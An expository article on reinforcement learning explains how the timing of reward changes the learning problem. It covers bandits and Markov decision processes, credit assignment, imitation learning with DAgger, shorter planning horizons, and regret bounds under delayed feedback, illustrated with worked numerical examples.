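# Delayed and immediate reinforcement: how the timing of reward changes the learning problem

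## What "delayed reward" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, trying to increase a number, called the *reward*, that measures how well it is doing. Engineers also call this number reinforcement, though Kaelbling, Littman and Moore warn in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, that psychologists use the word differently. After each choice, the learner receives a reward and finds itself in a new situation, but it isn't told which choice would have been best in the long run.

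The timing of reward greatly affects how hard it is to learn from. A program that picks an advert for each visitor to a website can judge every choice by itself, because it records at once whether the visitor clicks. A chess program can't tell a good move from a bad one until much later. People call this difficulty "delayed reward", but they use the same phrase for at least two other difficulties with different remedies, so we need some terms to tell them apart.

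### States, returns and values

Suppose a shopkeeper sets a price every morning and counts the profit every evening. While the customers are loyal, a fair price earns a profit of 10 that day and keeps them, and a high price earns 15 but drives them away for good. Once they have gone, any price earns 4 a day.

The *state*, s, is the situation the learner is in when it chooses, including everything about the past that matters for what follows. Here it is "loyal" or "lost", plus the number of days left if the shop is going to close. The *action*, a, is the price. A *policy*, π(a | s), is the learner's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always charge the fair price" is a policy. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *horizon*, H, is the number of decisions in it. The *trajectory* is the full record of the episode, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂,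 r₂ and so on, where r is the reward.

The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment t to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … (stopping at step H)

The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With γ = 1 and five days of trading, charging the fair price every day gives a return of 50, while charging the high price on the first day gives 15 + 4 × 4 = 31.

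Chance usually plays some part, in the world or in the policy, so the useful quantities are averages. Writing E for an average over everything left to chance, and supposing that the learner follows a stated policy afterwards:

- the *value* of a state is V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s];
- the *action value* is Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a];
- the *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), or how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state.

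For the policy "always fair", with five days left and loyal customers, V is 50 and Q for the high price is 31, so the advantage of the high price is −19. Some algorithms compare each action with the best one available instead of with the average. Cichosz's *Truncating Temporal Differences* gives that version of the formula, in which the best action scores 0 and every worse action gets a negative score. The two versions agree when the policy is the best possible.

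With γ = 0, the return is just the immediate reward, so the high price earns more, 15 against 10. A learner that chooses this way is *myopic*. If the shop never closes, charging the fair price forever is worth 10/(1 − γ), while charging the high price today is worth 15 + 4γ/(1 − γ). The fair price is worth more when γ exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45. We can also read γ as the chance that the episode continues for another step. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that this gives the learner an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), which is ten decisions when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

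Kaelbling and colleagues show how this choice can change the best action, using a small world with three routes. The first leads fairly soon to a reward of 2 at every step, the second leads after a longer wait to 10 at every step, and the third leads one step later still to 11 at every step. A learner that counts only the next five steps should take the first route, which is worth 6 in that time while the others are worth nothing. If the learner counts all future rewards, discounted with γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best. A learner that maximizes its long-run average reward should take the third. The three cases differ only in how far ahead the designer has set the learner to look, which is separate from any delay in the world itself.

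### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The shop is an example of a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a decision problem in which actions earn rewards and also influence the next state. A designer specifies an MDP by listing the states and actions, the expected reward R(s, a) for each state-action pair, and the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these quantities depend only on the present state and action. Gazi and colleagues observe that a designer can always satisfy this condition by defining the state as the entire history, but this creates an enormous number of states.

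In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a state (the "context"), picks an action and earns a reward, then sees a new context that its action did not influence. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the standard model, in which each context is drawn independently from the same distribution, and presents an MDP as the extension in which the context may change according to the actions taken.

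Gazi and colleagues describe a contextual bandit as an MDP with H = 1, meaning that each episode contains one decision. A thousand visitors to a website are then a thousand episodes of length one. The return is G₁ = r₁, with no later rewards for γ to multiply. The action value becomes Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a], the average reward for that action in that state. The best policy picks the action with the highest value, so a myopic learner has the right objective in a bandit.

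On the shop's last day, the choice of price becomes a bandit problem. There are no future earnings to protect, so the high price is best. With two days left, charging the fair price and then the high one earns 25 in total, while charging the high price immediately leads to a total of 19. Over five days, the best plan is to charge the fair price for four days and the high price on the last, for a total of 55. The best price depends on how many days are left, so the state should include that number.

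The distinction between a bandit and an MDP depends partly on what the designer counts as a round and an action. A designer can turn any MDP with a fixed horizon into a bandit by treating a whole episode as one round and a whole policy as one action, a construction that *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes. The drawback is that the number of options can become very large. Ten states with four actions in each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that make a fixed choice in every state, and a learner that treats these policies as unrelated ignores everything they have in common.

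The other qualification is that even in a bandit, a choice affects later ones through what the learner finds out. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to plan for this by treating the running tally of tries and successes as the state, which turns even the simplest slot-machine problem into an MDP. The problem is still a bandit, because the definition concerns the machines, and only the learner's knowledge changes.

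### Three properties that people run together

"Delayed reward" can mean that the learner finds out about a reward some time after the action that earned it. Suppose a company sends each customer one of several adverts and gets the sales figures three weeks later, with each sale labelled with the advert that prompted it. The labels show which advert deserves credit for each sale, and no customer's purchase depends on what another customer received, so the problem is still a contextual bandit. The only difficulty is that the company must keep choosing adverts for three weeks without knowing how the earlier ones did.

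"Delayed reward" can also refer to how many actions a single report covers. Suppose a pupil answers twenty unrelated questions and the teacher returns the paper within minutes, marked 14 out of 20, with no ticks or crosses. The report is prompt, and no answer affected the marks available for any other. But 38,760 different patterns of right and wrong answers give that total, and the pupil cannot tell which pattern is theirs. A single score for a whole trajectory like this is *outcome feedback*, while a separate score for each step is *process feedback*. The pupil could recover some of the missing detail by sitting the same paper again with one answer changed and comparing the totals.

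The remaining property is whether an action changes later states. For example, a chess player gives up a knight on move twelve and wins on move forty because of it. The sacrifice earns no reward when it happens, but it changes the position and therefore every choice both players face afterwards. Reporting the reward sooner would not help, because the reward for move twelve is zero. The player needs to know the action value of the sacrifice, which depends on the rest of the game.

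The shop is a purer case than chess, where a single result also covers all the moves. The shopkeeper gets a reward every evening for that day's price alone. The high price earns 15 on the first evening, and that reward is accurate, but it is a bad guide because the same price leads to rewards of only 4 on the following days. So a learner can receive a reward at every step while the effects of its actions are still unfolding. How often rewards come is separate from how long effects last. The exam is the opposite case, with one mark for twenty answers and no lasting effects.

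If each action's own reward were reported immediately in all four cases, the adverts and the exam would become ordinary bandit problems. The shop would not change, since its reporting was already perfect, and the chess player would receive a long series of accurate zeros.

A designer could describe the exam as an MDP with a reward of zero for each answer and the total mark at the end. Because that final reward depends on all twenty answers, the state would have to record them, so each answer would formally change the state. These changes only keep a record of past answers. Foresight is necessary when an action can change the value of what comes later, as an early chess move can. In the exam, the pupil's answer to question three doesn't affect the value of a good answer to question nine.

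The literature does not distinguish these usages. Kaelbling and colleagues use "delayed reward" for problems in which actions help determine the next state. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Long Horizon Rewards* (2023) uses "delayed rewards" for a much milder problem, in which the reward depends on one action taken a certain number of steps earlier. The same paper then studies a harder problem, in which the contexts of several past actions jointly determine the present reward. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* is more careful than most and lists delayed feedback and long-term consequences as two things that reinforcement learning adds to contextual problems.

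### Where the distinction came from

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, named the *credit-assignment* problem in 1961, before most of this vocabulary existed. He had games such as chess and checkers in mind. He wrote that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), and the problem is to work out how much each decision contributed. Minsky considered dividing the credit equally, so that if a million decisions went into a win, each would get a millionth. He thought this could work where the decisions are sufficiently independent of one another, but that a machine limited to such cases would be a weak problem solver.

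Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy problem in which a learner makes several choices, but only the first determines whether it gets a reward of 1. Splitting the credit equally would give some to the later choices, which don't affect the outcome. They also collect half a dozen restatements of Minsky's question from papers published between 2019 and 2022, and find that the informal idea has hardly changed, while researchers still lack an agreed mathematical definition of credit.

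The emphasis on time came in the 1980s. Sutton's doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), gave the problem its current name. Cichosz traces the contrast with *structural* credit assignment to the same thesis. Structural credit assignment is the problem of deciding which internal parts of the learner deserve the credit, such as the individual parameters of a neural network. Christopher Watkins's Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), treated reinforcement learning as learning to control an MDP, which connected the psychological-sounding phrase "delayed rewards" to a specific mathematical model.

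By 1996 the contrast was settled enough for Kaelbling and colleagues to open their survey with it. They begin with a single state and immediate reward, which is the slot-machine, or bandit, problem. If there are several states and reward is still immediate, they point out, the learner can run a separate copy of the bandit solution in each state. They then let actions determine the next state as well, and describe the result as a network of bandit problems in which the learner has to weigh where an action leads along with its immediate reward.

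## How immediate-reward methods work and why they fail

A website that shows each visitor one of two adverts can learn which is better with very little bookkeeping. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. For each advert, the learner stores n, the number of visitors who have seen it, and m, the average reward from those visitors. After each visitor it updates the numbers for the advert it showed:

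n ← n + 1, then m ← m + (r − m)/n

This gives the ordinary average without storing the old rewards. If 3 of the first 10 visitors clicked on an advert and the eleventh clicks too, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.7/11, which is 4/11.

A learner that always shows the advert with the higher average can get stuck on the worse one. Suppose 10% of visitors would click on one advert and 5% on the other, but the first visitor to see the better advert ignores it and the first to see the worse one clicks. The averages are now 0 for the better advert and 1 for the worse. The worse advert's average will drift down towards 0.05, but it will never reach 0, so the learner will never show the better advert again.

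To escape this trap, the learner has to *explore*, which means sometimes choosing an action that doesn't look best. A crude way is to choose at random one time in ten. *Thompson sampling* tries bad actions on fewer visitors. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each action's average reward, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the action with the highest draw. An action with few trials has a wide range, so it still gets picked sometimes, while a clearly bad action soon stops being picked. If there are many kinds of visitor, the learner can fit a model that predicts the reward from the visitor and the advert, instead of keeping separate averages for each kind.

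Immediate-reward methods assume that an action's reward measures its whole effect and that later situations don't depend on the action. The first assumption fails if the learner records only clicks and an advert brings few clicks but many purchases a week later. The second fails if an advert irritates people so much that they install an ad-blocker, because that changes who sees the next advert.

When both conditions hold, the problem is a contextual bandit, and the learner gains nothing by looking ahead. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) name two challenges that longer problems add. The learner must plan over many steps, and it doesn't know in advance how its actions move it between states.

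### A better action that earns nothing at first

The smallest problem that defeats a bandit learner has two states:

- In state A, "take" pays 1 and ends the episode, while "invest" pays 0 and leads to state B.
- In state B, "collect" pays 5 and "waste" pays −5, and either one ends the episode.

The best plan is to invest and then collect, for a return of 5. A myopic learner keeps an average immediate reward for each action in each state. In A, the averages are 1 for "take" and 0 for "invest", so it settles on "take". In B, which it visits only when it explores, it correctly learns to collect. It has data on both the move from A to B and the reward of 5 in B, but its method doesn't combine them when estimating the value of "invest".

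More data doesn't help. Suppose each payment varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1. The learner's estimate of the gap between "take" and "invest" has a standard error of 0.5 after 8 tries of each action and 0.1 after 200. The estimate converges to 1, which is the true difference between the immediate rewards but the wrong quantity for choosing between the actions.

A learner that counts later rewards can make the better choice. If it collects in B, the action value of "invest" is 0 + 5γ, where γ is the discount factor, and the action value of "take" is 1. "Invest" is therefore better when γ exceeds 0.2. A designer could also get the myopic learner to invest by adding a bonus of more than 1 to the reward for that action. A later section covers when such bonuses are safe.

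### An early action's value depends on later skill

Suppose the learner counts later rewards but has just started and acts at random in B. Half the time it collects 5 and half the time it loses 5, so "invest" is worth 0 on average and "take" is the better choice. Once the learner has learned to collect the 5 every time, "invest" is worth 5. The value of "invest" in A has changed only because the learner now acts differently in B.

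If the learner collects with probability p, then with γ = 1 the action value is

Q(A, invest) = 5p − 5(1 − p) = 10p − 5

This exceeds 1 only when p is above 0.6. A learner below that level is right to take the 1, given how badly it would play B. But if it stops investing, it stops visiting B and never improves there. A learner that picks at random one time in ten will invest in only one episode in twenty while it favours "take", so it gains practice in B slowly.

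Old data also slows the learner. Suppose its first 20 visits to B were random and averaged 0, and from then on it collects every time. If it scores "invest" by the plain average of all the returns that followed, it needs six more visits before the average passes 1. A plain average suits a bandit, where every past reward is an equally good sample of the same quantity. Here the early returns came from a policy the learner has abandoned, so it does better to give recent returns more weight. In a longer task, the return from each decision depends on the decisions after it, so the estimates have to settle roughly from the end of the episode backwards.

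In the worst case, exactly one sequence of actions leads to any reward, like the combination of a lock (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023, *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*). With two actions available at each of 30 steps, there are about a billion sequences, and any learner needs roughly half a billion episodes for an even chance of finding the right one.

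Most of the tasks on which researchers test their algorithms are much easier than this. Laidlaw and colleagues took 155 of them, including Atari games and small maze-like worlds, and computed every state and transition so they could work out exact action values. They then tested a simple shortcut that computes action values as if all later behaviour were random and always picks the action with the highest value. The shortcut gave an optimal policy in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

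The shortcut counts every reward to the end of the episode, so it isn't myopic, but it ignores that the learner will get better at what comes later. In many games that does no harm, because a position from which a random player does relatively well is also good for an expert. The example with A and B is an exception, because a random player in B loses as often as it wins. A learner that searches both steps exhaustively gets it right. Laidlaw and colleagues use this idea to measure difficulty. Their *effective horizon* is roughly how many steps a learner must search in full before random play afterwards ranks the options correctly. (In the previous section, the same phrase meant 1/(1 − γ), which depends only on the discount factor.) For most of the 155 tasks, their effective horizon is much shorter than the episode.

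These tasks have no randomness after the start. The researchers capped some episodes to keep the number of states manageable, with horizons between 10 and 200 steps. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness by making the games "sticky", meaning they sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one. The shortcut still approximately solved more than half of the sticky games.

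### Copying an expert who labels every step

The failures so far have come from rewards that arrive after the action that made them possible, but bandit-style methods can also fail without this delay. In *imitation learning*, an expert performs a task while the learner records each state and what the expert did there. In *behaviour cloning*, the learner then trains on these pairs as if they were unrelated examples. Every step has its own correct answer, so the learner doesn't have to assign credit to earlier actions.

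Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, uses the example of a car to explain what goes wrong. The learner copies a human driver's steering almost perfectly, but occasionally it steers slightly wrong. The car is then a little off centre, and the camera shows a view that hardly ever appeared in training, because the human stayed in the middle of the road. The learner is more likely to make a mistake on an unfamiliar view, and that mistake takes the car nearer the edge, where the view is even less familiar. The training labels were all correct, but they covered few of the states that the learner's own actions led it into.

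Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Let eₜ be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, measured in the states the expert reaches. Let ε be the average of eₜ over the H steps, so the eₜ add up to Hε. Suppose each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 is perfect performance. The proof has three steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner does exactly what the expert would do, so it meets the same states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ.
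2. After a first mistake at step t, the worst that can happen is a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. That is H − t + 1 in total, which is never more than H.
3. Adding up over all the steps, the extra cost is at most H × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_H) = H × Hε = εH².

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, a learner tested on the expert's own states makes one mistake per episode on average. When it acts for itself, its extra cost is at most 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the largest cost possible. A learner that always gets the first step wrong and every other step right also has an average error of 0.01 on the expert's states. If it can't recover from that first mistake when it acts for itself, its extra cost is the full 100.

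Errors spread evenly over the episode do less damage, but they still put the learner off course for far more than one step. If the learner has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake and spends an average of about 37 of the 100 steps off course. Matti Kääriäinen published a related example in 2006, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous answer. The formula for that example gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with the one mistake expected from the training error.

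The expected loss grows with the square of the episode length, which is easiest to see when errors are rare. If the agent errs on 1 in 10,000 steps and never recovers from a mistake, it loses about half a step on average in a 100-step episode and about two steps, four times as much, in a 200-step episode.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

The remedy is to collect the expert's answers in the states that the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

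1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself. In every state it reaches, the expert states what the right action would have been, but the learner's own action is the one that takes effect.
3. The learner adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones, trains again on the whole collection, and returns to step 2.

A car that drifts towards the edge now produces training examples of what to do near the edge. Suppose that the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps, this time measured in the learner's own states. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now suppose that the learner starts with control of all H steps and hands them to the expert one at a time, beginning with the last. Each handover replaces one decision, which makes a difference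 only when the two disagree, and then of at most u. The learner therefore loses at most uHε in total compared with the expert.

If an expert driver can recover from any single error while losing only 3 units of reward, then u = 3, and the bound for ε = 0.01 and H = 100 falls from 100 to 3. In the previous section's terms, u is how bad an action's advantage can be under the expert's policy. The improvement depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. On a cliff path, where one wrong step ends the journey, u can be as large as H, and the new bound is no better than the old one.

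Two conditions are implicit in ε. First, the learner has to reach a low error on the states it visits itself, which may be harder to label correctly than the states the expert visits. Bagnell's version of the guarantee is that either the growing collection of examples becomes too hard for the learner to fit, or one of the policies trained along the way performs well, though not necessarily the last one. Second, in practice, an expert has to be available to answer questions about situations that the expert would never have got into.

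Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the steering, and each round of training added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. Bagnell says it failed three or four times per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

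The second game was Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. The player trained to copy it often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of what to do when touching an obstacle. Again, more recordings of the expert made no difference, but DAgger got Mario unstuck because its later rounds included those positions. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of an average stage length of around 4,250.

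In a third test, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at each letter to help with the next. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. The gain is small, and Ross and colleagues point out that the learner's earlier guesses affect only a small part of its next input, since the image of each letter stays the same whatever it guessed before. Training on someone else's inputs hurts performance more when the learner's actions have a larger effect on its own later inputs.

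### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

The εH² bound takes the error rate per step as given and limits how much the errors can add up to over a long episode. In 2024 Foster and colleagues argued that the error rate also depends on the length of the demonstrations, and that plain imitation can avoid the quadratic penalty if it is trained with the right measure of error. A simplified version of their argument requires only counting.

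Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and that the learner chooses from a list of N candidate policies that includes the expert's. It watches n complete episodes and crosses out every candidate that would have disagreed with the expert anywhere. Consider a bad candidate that would depart from the expert at some point in a fraction q of episodes. It survives all n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). It follows that, except with a small probability δ, every surviving candidate has

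q ≤ log(N/δ)/n

This bound doesn't depend on the horizon H. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.01, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.2% of episodes, whether they last ten steps or ten thousand. Each departure loses at most H in reward, so the loss relative to the expert grows in proportion to H instead of H². If the whole episode earns a single score between 0 and 1, such as for a win or a loss, its length makes no difference.

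This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. A thousand demonstrations of 100 steps contain 100,000 labelled decisions, so a learner that departs once in 1.2% of episodes has an error rate of only 0.00012 per step. With that rate, εH² is 1.2, which matches the counting argument. The earlier example, with an error of 0.01 in episodes of 100 steps, describes a learner that has seen far too few demonstrations or cannot match the expert.

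When policies assign probabilities to actions instead of making fixed choices, the corresponding measure is the *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. Its sum over an episode is the negative log-probability of all the expert's choices together, so a learner that minimizes this sum fits whole episodes at once. Language models already train on text this way.

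The argument fails if the learner uses a separate policy for every step. With M options at each step there are Mᴴ candidates, so the logarithm of N grows in proportion to H, and the dependence on the squared horizon returns. The argument also fails if the expert's policy is not on the list, because the learner may then have to rule out every candidate. That was the situation in the Mario experiment, where the expert could consult the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the learner saw only features of the screen. The learner cannot match such an expert exactly, however many recordings it has. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) explains that interactive methods such as DAgger keep an advantage over offline copying because the learner sees the states its own actions lead to during training and can practise recovering from mistakes.

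The argument also fails for steering a kart, because the steering angle can take any value in a range. The learner's angle will never equal the expert's exactly, so the learner departs from the expert in every episode and q is always 1. The learner's performance then depends on whether small differences shrink or grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that they can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that is naturally stable, meaning that a disturbance dies away quickly if nobody interferes. They describe the result of Foster and colleagues as specific to discrete choices.

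The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart from the demonstrations alone. Each system has an expert policy that keeps it stable but would destabilize the other system. Both systems are stable when left alone, so a learner that did nothing would be safe, but it would not be copying either expert. If it tries to copy, its corrections push the wrong way in one of the two systems, and each small error produces a larger one. An error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

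In simulations of a hard case of this kind, sending random or zero commands led to larger errors at first than any trained policy, but those errors stopped growing, and by the end the untrained controllers had done better than all the trained ones. The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state with at most a fixed amount of added noise. Robot engineers often use other kinds of policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time ("action chunking"), and these did much better than plain copying in the same simulations. Expert demonstrations that cover a wide spread of states also help. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only by watching the expert can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

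Language models choose from a finite list of word fragments, which puts them on the favourable side of this divide, but they still lose accuracy over long tasks. If its errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error, and one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of completing 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that errors are not independent. They gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong, and a model was more likely to err when the preceding text contained its earlier errors. The effect also appeared in larger models, but it was weaker in models that reasoned at length before answering. A later section covers its consequences for conversations.

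### Why a shorter horizon can still help

To avoid these failures, a learner with plenty of data should look as far ahead as its task requires. When data is scarce, however, a learner that looks less far ahead can get a higher return, even when the designer judges it by the long-run total.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study a learner that estimates from experience where each action leads, then computes the best policy as if its estimates were exact. They distinguish the task's discount factor, which defines success, from the discount factor the learner uses as a setting when it plans. They ask whether the planning discount factor should ever be lower than the task's.

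One explanation for the benefit of a low planning value is that it protects against *overfitting*, in which a flexible method fits random quirks of a small sample. Suppose the learner knows the rewards but must estimate where actions lead. If the planning value is 0, only immediate rewards matter, so exactly one policy can be optimal, barring ties, and errors in those estimates do no harm. As the planning value rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on where actions lead, so errors can make the learner choose the wrong policy from a larger set. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, 1,024 policies make a fixed choice in each state, and at a high enough planning value at least 256 of them could be optimal.

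Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound with two parts. Write γ for the planning value, γ* for the true one, R for the largest possible reward, n for the number of samples of each action in each state, and C for a number that grows slowly with the count of candidate policies. With high probability, the loss from planning this way is at most

R(γ* − γ)/((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(C/2n)

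The first part is the loss from discounting future rewards too heavily, and it vanishes as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from inaccurate estimates, and it grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound shows the direction of the trade-off but is too loose to be much help in choosing a value of γ. With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.5, the first part alone is 98R, and no policy can lose more than 100R.

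In the experiments, the researchers generated 1,000 random worlds with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. In each world, the learner saw between 5 and 50 short trajectories of random behaviour. The discount factor that worked best for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to looking around three steps ahead, compared with a hundred for the true factor. Similarly, in a larger problem where a program planned by simulating possible futures, an intermediate planning depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

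These worlds probably make short horizons look better than they would elsewhere. Each action leads to one of five states chosen at random out of ten, so the effects of any choice fade after a few steps and planning far ahead gains little. In the example with A and B, a planning value below 0.2 gives the wrong answer however little data the learner has. A designer who doesn't know which kind of world the learner faces can hold back part of the data and use it to compare planning values. Jiang and colleagues found that this came close to the best fixed value at every sample size, although they warn that a small held-back sample can favour myopic policies.

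The argument for short horizons applies to a learner that treats its estimates as exact and can't choose what data it gets. Zhang and colleagues analyse a learner that gives a carefully calculated bonus to actions it has little data on, so that it tries them. They measure its *regret*, which is how much less total reward it earns over K episodes than the best policy would. For S states and A actions, with the total reward in each episode limited to 1, the regret is of order √(SAK) + S²A, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the unavoidable regret in a contextual bandit of the same size, and the second becomes negligible as episodes accumulate. The horizon affects the regret only through a logarithm. A long horizon therefore doesn't have to add much regret, provided that the learner can explore for long enough and make mistakes along the way.

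HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people with raised blood pressure to walk more. Five times a day, it decides whether to send a suggestion, and its reward is based on the number of steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes. A 90-day trial gives only 450 decisions per person, and the step counts are noisy because the wristband also registers stray hand movements. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), who designed the learning algorithm, note in *Personalized HeartSteps* that most similar earlier health apps used bandit methods, which maximize immediate reward and learn faster from such data. But a suggestion tends to help now and make the person less responsive later, so these methods may send too many. In a pilot study with 37 adults, suggestions appeared to have less effect on people who had recently received a lot of them, and those people's later rewards were lower too.

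The algorithm keeps most of the bandit method and adds a small amount of foresight. It tracks a "dosage" number for each person, which it multiplies by 0.95 at each decision time and raises by 1 whenever the app has sent a suggestion. A suggestion's contribution therefore halves in a little under three days. The algorithm uses a deliberately simple model of how dosage affects later activity to calculate how much activity would be lost later by sending one more suggestion. It favours sending the suggestion only when the expected immediate benefit exceeds that loss. Setting the loss to zero makes it an ordinary bandit learner.

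## When only the report is late

If HeartSteps suggestions had no effect on how people respond later, choosing them would be a bandit problem, even if the step counts arrived a week late. The app would just have to make 35 decisions before receiving the result of the first.

Researchers measure the cost of such a wait by how much it adds to the learner's regret, its shortfall against the best policy. In a bandit whose actions have fixed average rewards, let Δᵢ be the gap between the best action's average and the average of action i. The expected regret after n rounds is then

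Rₙ = the sum over all actions i of Δᵢ × E[number of times the learner picks i]

Suppose one advert sells to 10% of customers and another to 5%. A learner that shows the worse advert to 200 customers has a regret of 200 × 0.05 = 10 sales. Every learner that has to explore has some regret, but a good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of customers, so its average regret per customer shrinks towards zero.

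### Added or multiplied regret

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the effect of delay depends on whether the problem is *stochastic* or *adversarial*. In a stochastic problem, each action's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In an adversarial problem, the rewards can follow any sequence, as if an opponent had written it in advance, and regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight.

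For stochastic problems, they wrap an ordinary bandit algorithm in a system of queues, one for each advert:

1. When a report arrives, it goes into the queue for its advert.
2. The ordinary algorithm names the advert it wants to try next. If that advert's queue contains a report, the algorithm gets the report at once, without a new customer, and names another advert.
3. If the queue is empty, real customers see that advert until a report on it arrives.

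The inner algorithm never has to wait. It gets the reports in a different order from the sales, but this makes no difference when all the reports on an advert are draws from the same distribution. The only extra loss comes from customers who see a worse advert while its reports are outstanding. For each advert, this loss is at most Δᵢ times the largest number of its reports missing at any one time.

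If every report arrives 300 customers late, the extra regret with two adverts is at most 300 × 0.05 = 15 sales, whether the campaign reaches ten thousand customers or ten million. Lateness alone does limited damage because the learner makes only a fixed number of uninformed choices. It also does not have to plan ahead, since the action with the best immediate reward is still the right one. A similar limit holds when the delays are random. If they average 300 customers, some reports may take far longer, but over a million customers the expected peak number of missing reports is at most about 457, which raises the limit to 23 sales.

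The queues are wasteful when there are many adverts, because the learner waits for reports on one advert before it tries the next. With 99 adverts that sell to 5% of customers and one that sells to 10%, the bound on the extra regret is 99 × 15 = 1,485 sales. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the bound to the number of missing reports times the average gap, which is about 15 sales again, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

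The added loss can still be large. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender system whose reward depends on what a user does over the 60 days after a recommendation. If the system serves a million users a day, it makes 60 million choices before the first complete report. The paper's remedy is to estimate the final reward from each user's activity so far, which can remove most of the uncertainty long before day 60.

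The queues fail in adversarial problems, where a report from 300 customers ago may say nothing about the present. Joulani and colleagues instead run 301 copies of an ordinary algorithm, which take turns. Each copy gets its report before its next turn, so it has no delay, but it learns from only one customer in 301. If the ordinary algorithm's regret is at most f(n), the total is at most

301 × f(n/301)

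For a typical algorithm, f(n) is proportional to √n, so the delay multiplies the bound by √301, or about 17.3. If the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned, no method can avoid this kind of increase. An opponent can keep the rewards the same for 301 rounds and then change them, so that each report comes just too late to use.

Joulani and colleagues had no matching proof for bandits, where the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, and bandits turned out to be easier in this respect. The learner can spend the wait trying different actions, and the reports then tell it about many of them. With A actions and a total delay of D, summed over all rounds, the best possible regret is of order

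√(An) + √D

Delay adds a term here too, but the term grows with the length of the campaign. For 100 adverts, a million customers and a delay of 300, the formula gives 10,000 + 17,300 = 27,300, whereas multiplying 10,000 by 17.3 would give 173,000. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only their relative sizes can be compared. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) gives a bound of the same form for contextual bandits when the learner chooses from a finite list of policies.

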